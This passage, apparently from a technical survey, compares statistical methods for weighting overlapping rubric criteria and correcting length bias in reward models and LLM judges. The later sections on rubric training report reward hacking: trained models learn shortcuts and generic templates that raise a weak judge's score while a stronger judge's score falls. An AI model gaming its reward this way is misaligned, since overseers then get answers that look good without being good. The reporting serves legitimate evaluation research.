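Knowledge benefits users, but that doesn't justify giving it unlimited extra weight. If the helpfulness and honesty tests both mainly check whether the model knows the right answer, replacing one of them may be better than adjusting its scores. A leaderboard could measure knowledge under helpfulness and, under honesty, use a test like MASK to check whether the model's statements contradict its beliefs.

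Tests whose scores don't correlate with capability are especially useful for choosing between strong models. Among the more capable models in Wang and colleagues' expanded sample, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. A composite score dominated by capability would hide most of that difference.

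## What happens when the overlap is subtracted from the scores?

An analyst who thinks that helpfulness and honesty scores count the same thing twice can predict each answer's honesty score from its helpfulness score, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Statisticians call the difference a residual. This is a form of orthogonalization, which means transforming scores so that they no longer correlate. It always removes the correlation from the data used to calculate it, but the remaining score may no longer measure honesty.

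### Honesty minus what helpfulness predicts

For two scores with means of zero, the residual of the second after regression on the first is:

residual = x₂ − bx₁, where b = Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₁)

Here b is the slope of the straight line that best predicts x₂ from x₁. For standardised scores, b equals the correlation, which is 0.9 in the running example, so the residual is honesty − 0.9 × helpfulness. Its covariance with helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

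The residual measures how much more honest an answer is than its helpfulness would predict. An unhelpful answer can therefore get a better "adjusted honesty" score than a helpful one that raters found much more honest. The same thing happened in the previous section, where adjusting truthfulness for capability put the less truthful model first.

If the residual replaces honesty in the composite, the variance falls from 4.8 to 1 + 0.19 + 1 = 2.19. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have an effective weight of 46%, and the residual has 9%. Honesty therefore seems to have lost most of its influence, but writing out the composite gives a different picture:

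helpfulness + (honesty − 0.9 × helpfulness) + harmlessness = 0.1 × helpfulness + honesty + harmlessness

An answer still gains 1 point if it improves by one standard deviation on honesty alone, but only 0.1 points if it improves by the same amount on helpfulness alone. The effective weights count everything the two criteria share as helpfulness, even though most of it now enters the sum through the honesty rating.

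To give the three criteria equal effective weights, the analyst can divide the residual by its standard deviation, 0.44. It then carries a third of the composite's variance, and the formula in terms of the original ratings becomes:

−1.06 × helpfulness + 2.29 × honesty + harmlessness

Making an answer more helpful without making it more honest now lowers its score. Removing a correlation and standardising the result seem harmless, but together they give helpfulness a negative weight, which hardly anyone would choose deliberately.

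### How much of the residual is noise?

Subtraction removes what two ratings have in common, but it keeps the random error in both of them. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.92, so that independent random error makes up 0.08 of its variance. The error in the residual is then:

0.08 + 0.9² × 0.08 = 0.145

Measurement error accounts for 76% of the residual's variance of 0.19, so less than a quarter reflects real differences between honesty and helpfulness, even though both original ratings were very reliable.

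Rescaling the residual enlarges the error along with everything else. If the harmlessness rating is equally reliable, random error makes up 5% of the sum's variance originally, 7% after subtraction, and 20% after subtraction and rescaling.

Adding raters would make the residual more reliable, but slowly. The earlier reliability estimate of 0.92 was for the average of three raters, each with a reliability of 0.79. If the true correlation stayed the same and the raters' errors were independent, about 12 raters would have to score every answer before half of the residual reflected real differences between the answers rather than rater error.

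In HelpSteer2, subtracting the part of the correctness scores that helpfulness predicts would leave a variance of 0.12, less than the 0.15 that independent errors alone would produce. The two ratings seem to share errors, which would cancel in the subtraction, but we can't tell from these figures whether the remainder contains any real difference between the two criteria.

### Several criteria, and which one comes first

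The Gram–Schmidt process applies the same subtraction to any number of criteria. The analyst puts them in order, keeps the first unchanged, and removes from each later one whatever the earlier ones predict:

r₁ = x₁

r₂ = x₂ − b₂₁r₁

r₃ = x₃ − b₃₁r₁ − b₃₂r₂

Each coefficient bᵢⱼ is Cov(xᵢ, rⱼ) / Var(rⱼ). The resulting scores are uncorrelated. In the running example, harmlessness stays the same wherever it comes in the order, because it is independent of the other two.

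If harmlessness conflicts with the other criteria, the process adds points instead of removing them. With a correlation of −0.3 between harmlessness and each of the others, as in an earlier variation of the example, the third score is:

harmlessness + 0.16 × helpfulness + 0.16 × honesty

A detailed and accurate answer to a dangerous request might be one standard deviation above average on both helpfulness and honesty. Subtracting the overlap would raise its harmlessness score by 0.32, because it scored higher on harmlessness than helpful, honest answers usually do. This adjustment would not help a developer who wants such answers to score low on harmlessness.

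The order also affects the result. If the analyst puts honesty first and subtracts 0.9 × honesty from helpfulness, the composite becomes helpfulness + 0.1 × honesty + harmlessness. The table applies both orders to two invented answers with average harmlessness.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Plain sum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Helpfulness first | 0.30 | **0.93** |
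| Helpfulness first, residual rescaled | −0.61 | **1.75** |
| Honesty first | **1.02** | 0.39 |
| Honesty first, residual rescaled | **2.08** | −0.27 |

The answers tie on the plain sum, but B wins if helpfulness comes first and A wins if honesty does. The correlation is the same in both directions, so the data can't show which order is right. Choosing an order means deciding which quality should count when the two disagree. It is easy to get this backwards, because the original ratings for the criterion that comes first end up with the smaller weight. With five criteria there are 120 possible orders. Whitening, a related transformation, can treat all the criteria alike, but it too enlarges small differences that may be mostly noise.

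### How ArmoRM subtracts verbosity

Subtracting something is easier to justify when it isn't one of the qualities developers want. Wang and colleagues did this with verbosity in ArmoRM, the 19-score reward model described earlier. A second network, called a gate, sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. For example, it can give more weight to safety when a prompt is likely to provoke dangerous answers.

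The gate's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, no such weighting is likely to cancel the preference. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust each score before the gate combines them:

adjusted score i = score i − λᵢ × verbosity score

They choose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With ordinary correlation, λᵢ would be the regression slope b. The verbosity score is ArmoRM's own prediction of how a HelpSteer annotator would rate the answer's verbosity, not a count of words.

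This guarantees that, on UltraFeedback, no adjusted score tends to rise or fall with predicted verbosity overall. The final reward still might, because the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, and a sum of scores can correlate with verbosity even when each score's rank correlation with it is zero.

The same λᵢ can remove too much or too little on other data. Suppose a standardised score correlates at 0.3 with verbosity on the reference data, so λᵢ is about 0.3. On prompts where the two are unrelated, the adjusted score would correlate at −0.29 with verbosity, so it would tend to be higher for short answers. On prompts where they correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.35 would remain.

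Subtracting a fixed multiple can also fail to remove a nonlinear preference. If a reward model gave medium-length answers the highest scores, the rank correlation between score and length could already be zero, so λᵢ would be zero and the preference would remain.

Training with the reward also leads the language model to write answers unlike those in UltraFeedback. If it learned to pad its answers in a way that didn't raise ArmoRM's verbosity score, the padding would go unpenalised. If λᵢ were too large for the new answers, training would reward the model for leaving out useful detail.

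ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model with the same Llama-3 8B architecture. But Wang and colleagues also trained ArmoRM on 19 kinds of rating and added the gate. They report no score for ArmoRM without the verbosity penalty, so the penalty could have produced most of the improvement, had no effect, or even lowered the score slightly.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, later tested ArmoRM with pairs of answers designed to differ in one surface feature. Length had almost no effect on the reward (−0.02 standard deviations), while confident wording raised it by 2.40 and formatting by 0.91. This would be expected if the penalty removed a preference for length and left other preferences in place. But the length test used three pairs and the other two tests used two each, far too few to establish any of these effects.

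### Does subtracting length make rewards more accurate?

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested subtracting only the effect of length, without retraining the reward models. Their method estimates the reward a model typically gives to answers of about the same length and subtracts it from each answer's score. It fits a separate line around each length, giving nearby lengths more influence, so it can follow a preference that rises and then falls as answers get longer.

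The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average, so it treats any average difference in reward between them as bias. It therefore has the same weakness as the leaderboard corrections when longer answers really are better.

Across 33 reward models, the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A simpler correction, a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, reduced it only to 0.209 because it made some models score short answers higher. Combining the penalty with the local estimate raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, though four models' scores fell by up to about one point.

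Part of that gain may come from RewardBench's own tilt towards shorter answers, described earlier.

A fixed penalty is hard to set because reward models use different scales. The penalty takes 0.6 points off an answer that is 600 characters longer than the other. In Nadaf's tests, the average gap between a good and a bad answer was 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM, depending on the quality tested, and 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork, another reward model. The same penalty would therefore outweigh the gap in ArmoRM's scores but have little effect on Skywork's.

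Huang and colleagues also asked five language models for normal, concise and detailed answers to the AlpacaEval questions and measured how much each model's win rate varied across the three. For eight reward models, the variation was 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty and 9% to 12% with the local estimate. Less variation isn't automatically better, since asking for more detail can improve an answer, but the local estimate has the practical advantage of needing no manual adjustment for each reward model.

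Huang and colleagues tested whether the corrected rewards were also better for training. They had two reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained two small language models to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Compared with training on uncorrected rewards, subtracting the length estimate raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. Training lowered the models' average results on eight other benchmarks, but by less when the rewards were corrected. These results are the kind of evidence on training that is missing for ArmoRM, but they come from one fixed set of answers scored in advance. A model that keeps writing new answers in response to its reward has more opportunity to exploit any remaining bias.

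### Correct code with comments

When quality has an objective test, researchers can directly check the assumption that a surface feature is unrelated to it. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) prepared four solutions to each of 353 programming problems: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. They ran every solution to confirm which worked. Comments were equally common in correct and buggy code, so they carried no information about correctness.

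An older public reward model scored the plain correct solution higher than the commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time. Weon and Kang then subtracted the part of the reward that a set of surface features predicted.

| | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of comments on correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of comments on buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Prefers plain correct code to commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
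| Prefers commented correct code to plain buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

The remaining effects of comments were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the average advantage of correct over buggy code hardly changed. But the reward model became only slightly better at finding bugs. The average of the two preference rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%, because the model improved where comments had misled it but got worse by almost as much where they had happened to help.

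Subtracting length alone made matters worse, raising the effect of adding documentation to correct code from +0.08 to +0.62. The reward model gave higher scores for documentation but lower scores for a bare comment line, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount. The fuller correction also failed to carry over to new kinds of edit. On three comment styles that Weon and Kang held out, it overcorrected the effect in one, reduced it in another and increased it in the third.

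In most real data, surface features carry some information about quality. Weon and Kang tested this with a small model that judged whether a sentence answered a question. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it scored a randomly chosen correct sentence above a randomly chosen incorrect one. In cases where surface features such as length and shared words pointed to the wrong verdict, subtraction raised accuracy from 0.706 to 0.882. Across all cases, it lowered accuracy from 0.932 to 0.836. Subtraction lowered overall accuracy in all seven datasets where it helped on the misleading cases.

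Higher accuracy on the misleading cases after subtraction is weak evidence that the original score was biased, because the way those cases were chosen favours subtraction. In an artificial example, Weon and Kang built a score that gave no weight to the surface feature. Subtraction still raised accuracy on the misleading cases from 0.903 to 0.987, while overall accuracy fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

They also simulated a score that did give unwanted weight to a surface feature. When the feature was unrelated to quality, subtraction raised accuracy from 0.783 to 0.951. When the feature had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, subtraction lowered accuracy from 0.933 to 0.737. It removed the feature in both cases, but in the second it also removed much of the quality. Subtracting helpfulness from honesty carries the same risk, and their correlation is even higher.

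A strong correlation between a score and a surface feature also doesn't prove that the feature influenced the rater. Three LLM judges were good at telling correct from buggy code and showed no overall preference for comments. Weon and Kang selected samples in which comments were increasingly concentrated in the correct code. Format then predicted the judges' scores because the judges were accurate. Where this pattern was strongest, subtracting the overlap reduced the judges' rate of preferring correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

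Subtracting the overlap can bring the correlation to zero and still leave a non-linear relationship. On one set of sentence pairs, the original score predicted the verdict suggested by surface features with an accuracy of 0.581 in a non-linear test, where 0.5 is chance. After subtraction, the linear relationship was gone, but accuracy on the non-linear test rose to 0.827.

### An earlier dispute about halo

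Personnel psychologists argued about the same kind of correction in the 1980s. In 1980, Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed a way to remove halo from employee ratings. A supervisor rates each employee's overall performance and specific qualities, such as punctuality, and the analyst subtracts from each specific rating whatever the overall rating predicts. According to the Center for Effective Organizations, the four researchers argued that this would provide purer measures of performance for checking whether hiring tests work.

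Three critics, Harvey, Hulin and Murphy, responded in 1982. One reply, *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, argues that the method treats the whole correlation between specific and overall ratings as rater error. Punctuality, care and skill do make someone a better employee, so these qualities should correlate with overall performance. Subtracting the overall rating therefore removes some true performance along with the halo.

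In their reply, *Statistical control of halo*, Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) suggested ways to estimate more accurately how strongly the specific ratings should correlate. This is sensible because an analyst who knew the true correlations could remove only the excess. But in suggesting it, they conceded that the overall rating alone can't show how much to subtract. Eckes and Jin describe one possible source of this information, a set of expert ratings assumed to be largely free of halo, although experts are expensive and may be subject to halo themselves.

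The critics' objection is easy to reproduce with honesty ratings. In an invented example, T is an answer's real general quality, B is the rater's liking for its style, and u is the part of honesty unrelated to general quality. All three are standardised and independent:

true honesty = 0.8T + 0.6u

honesty rating = true honesty + 0.5B

The style bias makes the rating imperfect, but its correlation with true honesty is still 0.89. Now the analyst subtracts whatever an overall rating predicts. That overall rating is a mixture of T and B, and the result depends on the proportions:

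| Share of the overall rating's variance due to style bias | Correlation of the adjusted rating with true honesty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Subtraction works perfectly if the overall rating is pure bias. It makes the honesty rating more accurate only when bias makes up more than three quarters of the overall rating, and less accurate when the share is lower. If the overall rating is an even mixture of bias and real quality, the honesty rating of an answer with high real quality (T = 1) and nothing else unusual falls from 0.80 to 0.15.

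The correlation between the honesty rating and the overall rating is a poor guide to how much of the overall rating is quality and how much is bias. The correlation is 0.72 when the overall rating is all quality, 0.82 when it is an even mixture, and 0.45 when it is all bias. In this example, an analyst who subtracted the overall rating because the correlation looked suspiciously high would be most likely to do so when subtracting was harmful.

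In Sunkavalli's English samples, trained people's ratings of different qualities of essays had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli attributes such correlations mainly to real differences in writing ability, so subtracting an overall score would remove much of that ability from every rating.

*Control of Halo Error* (1985) instead proposes multiple regression, with halo treated as a suppressor variable. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling an irrelevant part of another variable. To apply this to honesty, an analyst could have experts check a sample of answers against reliable sources, then find which combination of the honesty and overall ratings best predicts the experts' findings.

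In the even mixture above, the best combination subtracts 0.44 times the overall rating and raises the correlation with true honesty from 0.89 to 0.94. Full subtraction uses 0.92 times the overall rating and lowers the correlation to 0.75. But finding the best combination requires an independent measure of honesty for at least some answers. An analyst who has only the ratings can remove a correlation but can't tell whether the honesty score has improved.

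### When subtraction is defensible

Subtraction is easiest to defend when the analyst has measured the subtracted factor separately and the people who use the score agree that this factor has no value of its own. An overall rating from the same rater usually fails both conditions, because it already includes the rater's view of the answer's honesty and because users want overall quality.

Helpfulness also fails the second condition when the analyst subtracts it from honesty, because users value helpfulness. If the only reason for subtracting is that the pair has too much influence on the composite, changing the weights would address that without redefining honesty as the difference between the honesty score and the score that helpfulness predicts.

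Length is a better candidate for subtraction. A program can count characters without judging quality, and few people want extra words for their own sake. But Weon and Kang's experiments show that subtracting the effect of a worthless feature can greatly reduce accuracy when that feature occurs together with a valuable one. Estimating the effect of length from answers edited to differ in length but not content would reduce this risk, although such edits are hard to make (see the section on detection).

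Weon and Kang recommend using the adjusted score to investigate a rater's weaknesses, never to replace the original score. They also recommend publishing both scores, along with any loss of overall accuracy. This advice may be too strict where an independent test shows that the correction helps, as with some of the length-corrected rewards. But it fits adjusted honesty scores well, because these scores can rise when an answer becomes less helpful without becoming more honest.

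## Can weights be set so that overlapping criteria do not count extra?

An analyst can also leave the ratings unchanged and lower the weights of the criteria that overlap. An honesty score then still measures honesty, but it contributes less to the composite.

In the running example, helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.9 and harmlessness is independent of both. If a scheme treats the correlated pair alike and gives harmlessness a weight of 1, it has only one number left to choose, the weight c for each of the other two. The sum of the helpfulness and honesty ratings has a variance of 3.8, so:

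effective weight of harmlessness = 1 / (1 + 3.8c²)

### Six schemes compared

In this table, Σ is the covariance matrix, which equals the correlation matrix for standardised ratings, and **1** is a column of ones. The weights are rescaled for easy comparison.

| Scheme | Formula | Weights (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness) | Effective weight of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | **1** | 1, 1, 1 | 21% |
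| First principal component | Leading eigenvector of Σ | 1, 1, 0 | 0% |
| Whitening with equal weights | Σ^(−1/2)**1** | 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 33% |
| Inverse covariance | Σ^(−1)**1** | 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 49% |
| CRITIC | Standard deviation × sum of (1 − correlation) | 0.55, 0.55, 1 | 47% |
| Grouping by factor | Average each group, standardise, then add | 0.51, 0.51, 1 | 50% |

The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. In the earlier comparison of two models, A scored higher on helpfulness and honesty, and B scored higher on harmlessness. A ranks first if c is above 0.875 or if harmlessness has no weight, so it ranks first under the top two schemes in the table, and B ranks first under the other four.

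Using the first principal component makes double counting worse. It is the weighted sum with the largest variance for a given sum of squared weights, and criteria that rise and fall together produce the most variance. It therefore gives more weight to overlapping criteria and, in this example, none to harmlessness. If harmlessness had a correlation of −0.3 with each of the other two, its weight would be −0.56, and an answer would lose points for being more harmless.

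Whitening turns the three ratings into three uncorrelated scores with equal variance, which the analyst then adds. Whitened helpfulness is 1.94 × helpfulness − 1.22 × honesty, and whitened honesty swaps the two ratings. In the sum, helpfulness and honesty each have a weight of about 0.73. But two of the three whitened scores come from this near-duplicate pair, so the pair still accounts for two thirds of the composite's variance. Whitening removes the increase from two thirds to 79% caused by the correlation, but not the increase from a half to two thirds caused by listing one quality twice.

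Inverse covariance weights give every criterion the same covariance with the composite, so each criterion's effective weight equals its share of the nominal weights. Helpfulness and honesty have a combined weight of 1.05, so together they count as slightly more than one rating. If all the criteria measured a single quality equally well and differed only in their errors, these weights would give the most precise estimate of that quality. The economist Michael Anderson used them in 2008 to combine many outcomes of preschool programmes into a summary index, in which outcomes that largely repeated others counted for less.

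Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis proposed CRITIC in 1995 for decisions with several criteria. It weights each criterion by its standard deviation times a sum that is larger when the criterion correlates less with the others. The sum is (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0) = 1.1 each for helpfulness and honesty, and 2 for harmlessness. The resulting weights are close to inverse-covariance weights in this example, but CRITIC can correct too little in a longer list. If a rubric contains five copies of one criterion and two independent ones, the copies still account for 58% of the composite's variance. They would account for 93% under equal weights and a third under an even split between the three distinct qualities.

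The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes factor-based weighting, which groups criteria that load on the same factor and then combines the groups. In the running example, helpfulness and honesty form one group and harmlessness the other, so equal weights for the two standardised groups give harmlessness 50%. But the handbook's worked example weights each group by the variance that its factor explains. Here, those weights would be 1.9 to 1, which would reduce harmlessness to about 23% and restore most of the double counting.

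Which of these percentages is right depends on the purpose. If a designer considers helpfulness and honesty to be two separate benefits that happen to occur together, giving each criterion a third of the weight may be reasonable. If they are one quality under two names, harmlessness should have half the weight. The ratings are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the ratings cannot determine which weights are right.

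### Whitened weights in tests of LLM judges

Shen and colleagues tested whitened weights as part of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method that writes a rubric for each prompt. A language model drafts criteria after reading eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, because widely satisfied criteria do little to distinguish answers. The method discards criteria that overlap substantially with others or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejections. On average, the rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

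The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both now old models. The JudgeBench test has 350 pairs of answers, and PPE uses human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Rubric and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| New rubric, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
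| New rubric, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| New rubric, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the new criteria account for 14.4 of the 17.7 points gained, and whitening for the other 3.3. Whitening accounts for a larger share of the gain with Llama, half on JudgeBench and two thirds on PPE. It does only slightly better than weights chosen by a language model. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the difference is 0.9 points, or about three pairs of answers.

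The criteria also depended heavily on the sample answers. When Shen and colleagues replaced one of the two strong models supplying the samples with a small Llama model, GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 60.3%, so the weighting did not make up for the poorer criteria.

Whitening was most useful when the method kept adding criteria for longer. With a limit of 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy fell to 66.3% with equal weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitened ones, which fits the idea that whitening protects against overlap as criteria accumulate. But a limit of 15 gave the best result on JudgeBench with all three sets of weights, so that choice may have slightly improved the main results.

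### The assumptions behind whitening

Shen and colleagues justify whitened weights with the ratio introduced earlier, the squared combined signal divided by the variance of the combined error. Let μ list how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and let Σ now be the covariance of the criteria's errors. The weights Σ^(−1)μ maximise the ratio.

Estimating μ requires answers for which the right verdict is known. If the criteria were all equally informative, the best weights would be the inverse covariance weights in the table. Shen and colleagues instead assume that, after whitening, each criterion is equally likely to carry the signal. They choose the weights with the best worst-case result, which are Σ^(−1/2)**1**.

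In the running example, whitened weights would be ideal if helpfulness and honesty were each 1.38 times as informative as harmlessness. That could be true of some judging tasks, but the correlations are no reason to expect it.

A second difficulty is that the theory requires the covariance of the errors, but the method estimates Σ from the scores, using answers without known verdicts. Two criteria may agree because they share an error or because both correctly rate good answers highly. Whitening does not distinguish between these cases, so it can lower a criterion's weight for agreeing with other accurate criteria.

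### Correlation compared with importance

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang and colleagues gave every method the same criteria and yes-or-no verdicts, so that only the weights differed. Whitened weights were more accurate than equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

Their own method sets weights by importance. A language model compares every pair of criteria and decides which matters more for the prompt. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The method converts the comparisons into weights and has the model reconsider its comparisons if too many contradict each other, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

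These importance weights gained 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights and beat whitening on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Yang and colleagues chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark.

They also used the scores as rewards to train three small language models, then evaluated each model on five measures. Whitening beat equal weights in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and importance weights beat whitening in all 15. Deciding which criteria matter therefore seems to help at least as much as correcting for correlation.

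Importance weights do not solve double counting. If a rubric lists an important requirement in three different wordings, each wording can get a high weight, so the requirement still counts three times. A developer could combine importance weights with a correction for overlap, but Yang and colleagues tested the two separately.

### CRITIC weights in training

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses CRITIC to set the weights while training a language model. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge compares every pair of answers on each of three to five criteria. An answer's score on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins, counting a tie as half a win.

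CRITIC then gives more weight to criteria on which the eight answers differ and less to criteria that produce similar rankings. The method blends these weights with importance weights from the rubric. It doesn't add the weighted scores. Instead, it calculates how far each answer is from the best and worst scores in the group:

reward = distance from the worst / (distance from the worst + distance from the best)

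The table shows how the trained model's average score on four benchmarks changed when the researchers altered one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Importance weights only | 60.24 |
| Entropy, which measures spread but not correlation, instead of CRITIC | 61.46 |
| Weights based on principal components instead of CRITIC | 62.16 |
| Weighted average instead of distances | 59.83 |
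| Separate scores for each answer instead of pairwise comparisons | 57.86 |

Adding CRITIC to the importance weights raised the average by 2.78 points. The average was 1.56 points higher with CRITIC than with entropy, so correcting for correlation may explain about half of the 2.78-point gain, although the two methods also measure spread differently. Pairwise comparisons and the distance formula each made a larger difference than the weights did.

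How the weights were combined also mattered. Multiplying CRITIC weights by importance weights gave an average of 59.98, slightly worse than using importance weights alone.

The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged the answers both during training and on all four benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from learning that judge's preferences.

Eight answers are also very few for estimating a correlation. Two unrelated criteria would show a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 about one time in 20. The calculation of spread first stretches each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1, which can hide how little the scores varied. If the answers' win rates on a criterion range only from 3/7 to 4/7, the stretched scores look as varied as those on a criterion that clearly separates good answers from bad ones.

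### Removing duplicates

A designer can avoid some of these calculations by listing each requirement once. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for repetition in a set of generated rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria. They removed one to three criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, changed by no more than 0.42 percentage points.

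They concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. That is plausible, but the reward model also took the two answers as input, so it might have learned to compare them without relying much on the rubric. Removing even a distinctive criterion would then have little effect.

Their alternative is to write fewer criteria. A language model first analyses the preferred and rejected answers, citing passages from each, then writes only the criteria that explain the difference. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge using it chooses the preferred answer. This method should exclude generic criteria that both answers satisfy, but a rubric built to explain one pair could miss a requirement that does not separate those two answers.

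Deleting exact copies is safe as long as the designer did not repeat them on purpose. Paraphrases are harder to handle. In the experiment described earlier, accuracy fell when a language model merged similar criteria and removed conflicting ones. Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which also uses a language model to remove overlapping criteria, produced good results, but Shen and colleagues did not report how much the filter contributed.

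A cautious designer could merge two criteria only if no possible answer would satisfy one and fail the other. If such an answer is possible, the designer can keep both criteria and split a single weight between them, which preserves the distinction without making the shared requirement count extra.

### Fixed budgets for categories

Dividing a weight in advance also works for long rubrics. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a test in which AI agents build financial models. The test has 129 criteria in 12 categories, and between 105 and 126 criteria apply to each task. A category's weight is the same in every task, however many of its criteria apply.

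When each category has a fixed number of points, adding another criterion about number formats takes points only from other criteria in that category. This limits the "splitting bias" described earlier.

A fixed budget sets a category's points, but its effective weight also depends on how much its scores vary. Suppose two categories have equal budgets and five yes-or-no criteria each, and half of all answers satisfy each criterion. In the first category the five verdicts always agree, while in the second they are independent. The average score then has a variance of 0.25 in the first category and 0.05 in the second, so the first accounts for 83% of the variance in the total. Standardising the category scores before adding them would equalise their influence.

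A total score can also hide a serious failure. On MBABench-2.0, an agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and format. Poeltl and colleagues use a pass rate as their main measure. They also report the score because many agents pass no tasks. To pass, a spreadsheet must have correct final calculations and no more than a few violations at each of four levels of importance. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

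A similar rule could protect honesty or harmlessness. For example, a developer could reject any answer that contains invented sources, however many points it earned for helpfulness. This rule would not depend on the weights.

### Why repetition matters more in training

A repeated criterion changes only the scores on a leaderboard, but in training it also changes the model's answers. If a rubric lists one requirement three times, satisfying it counts three times towards the reward, so training pushes the model harder towards answers that satisfy it. An easy way to satisfy it, such as opening with a tidy summary, can then spread to answers on many prompts.

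In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues measured how training on a fixed rubric can go wrong. GPT-4o mini judged the model's answers during training, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers to a separate set of questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

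Repeated criteria are only one possible cause. The weaker judge also gave credit for requirements that the answers did not meet, and many criteria were generic enough that the same template could earn credit on different prompts.

One tested remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. But if a requirement appears three times and each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three copies are dropped in only 12.5% of steps. In the rest, at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour.

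Their second method, block dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The repeated requirement then disappears in half of the steps. Yang and colleagues form the groups before training, using a program that compares the meaning of the criteria, so the method requires no extra judgements.

Neither method changes the relative weights on average, so over the whole of training a requirement with three copies still has about three times the weight of a requirement with one. The methods help because they make the reward for any one shortcut less consistent, while an answer that is better in many respects scores well whichever criteria remain.

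For the 8-billion-parameter model, independently dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons, which covered both subjects and three model sizes.

The evidence for block dropout is weaker than those six results suggest, because nearly all of them compare single training runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with each method:

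| Training runs | Independent dropout | Block dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Later | 23.1% | 25.9% |

The reported gain of 2.8 points comes from the later runs, but independent dropout did better in the earlier runs. The two runs with independent dropout also differ by 3.1 points, more than any of the six reported gains.

They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a prompt differ most. The stronger judge's score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for training without correction. Verdicts may differ most on criteria that the model is just learning to exploit, in which case POW3R would speed up the exploitation. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, POW3R averaged 52.98, while ordinary GRPO with one overall score for each answer averaged 54.77. These results suggest that the spread of verdicts, which is one of the two parts of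 CRITIC, is a poor guide to a criterion's importance when used alone.

### Objections to statistical weights

Covariances don't show how important each criterion is. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth criterion to the running example and a faulty rater scores it at random. The random scores don't correlate with anything, so schemes designed to reduce overlap treat them as valuable new information.

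| Scheme | Share of the composite's variance from the random scores |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17% |
| Whitening | 25% |
| CRITIC | 26% |
| Inverse covariance | 33% |

Real criteria can cause a milder version of this problem. If raters find harmlessness hard to judge, random error lowers its correlations with the other criteria, which can raise its weight. A trivial criterion, such as whether an answer uses British spelling, can also get a large weight if it is unrelated to the others.

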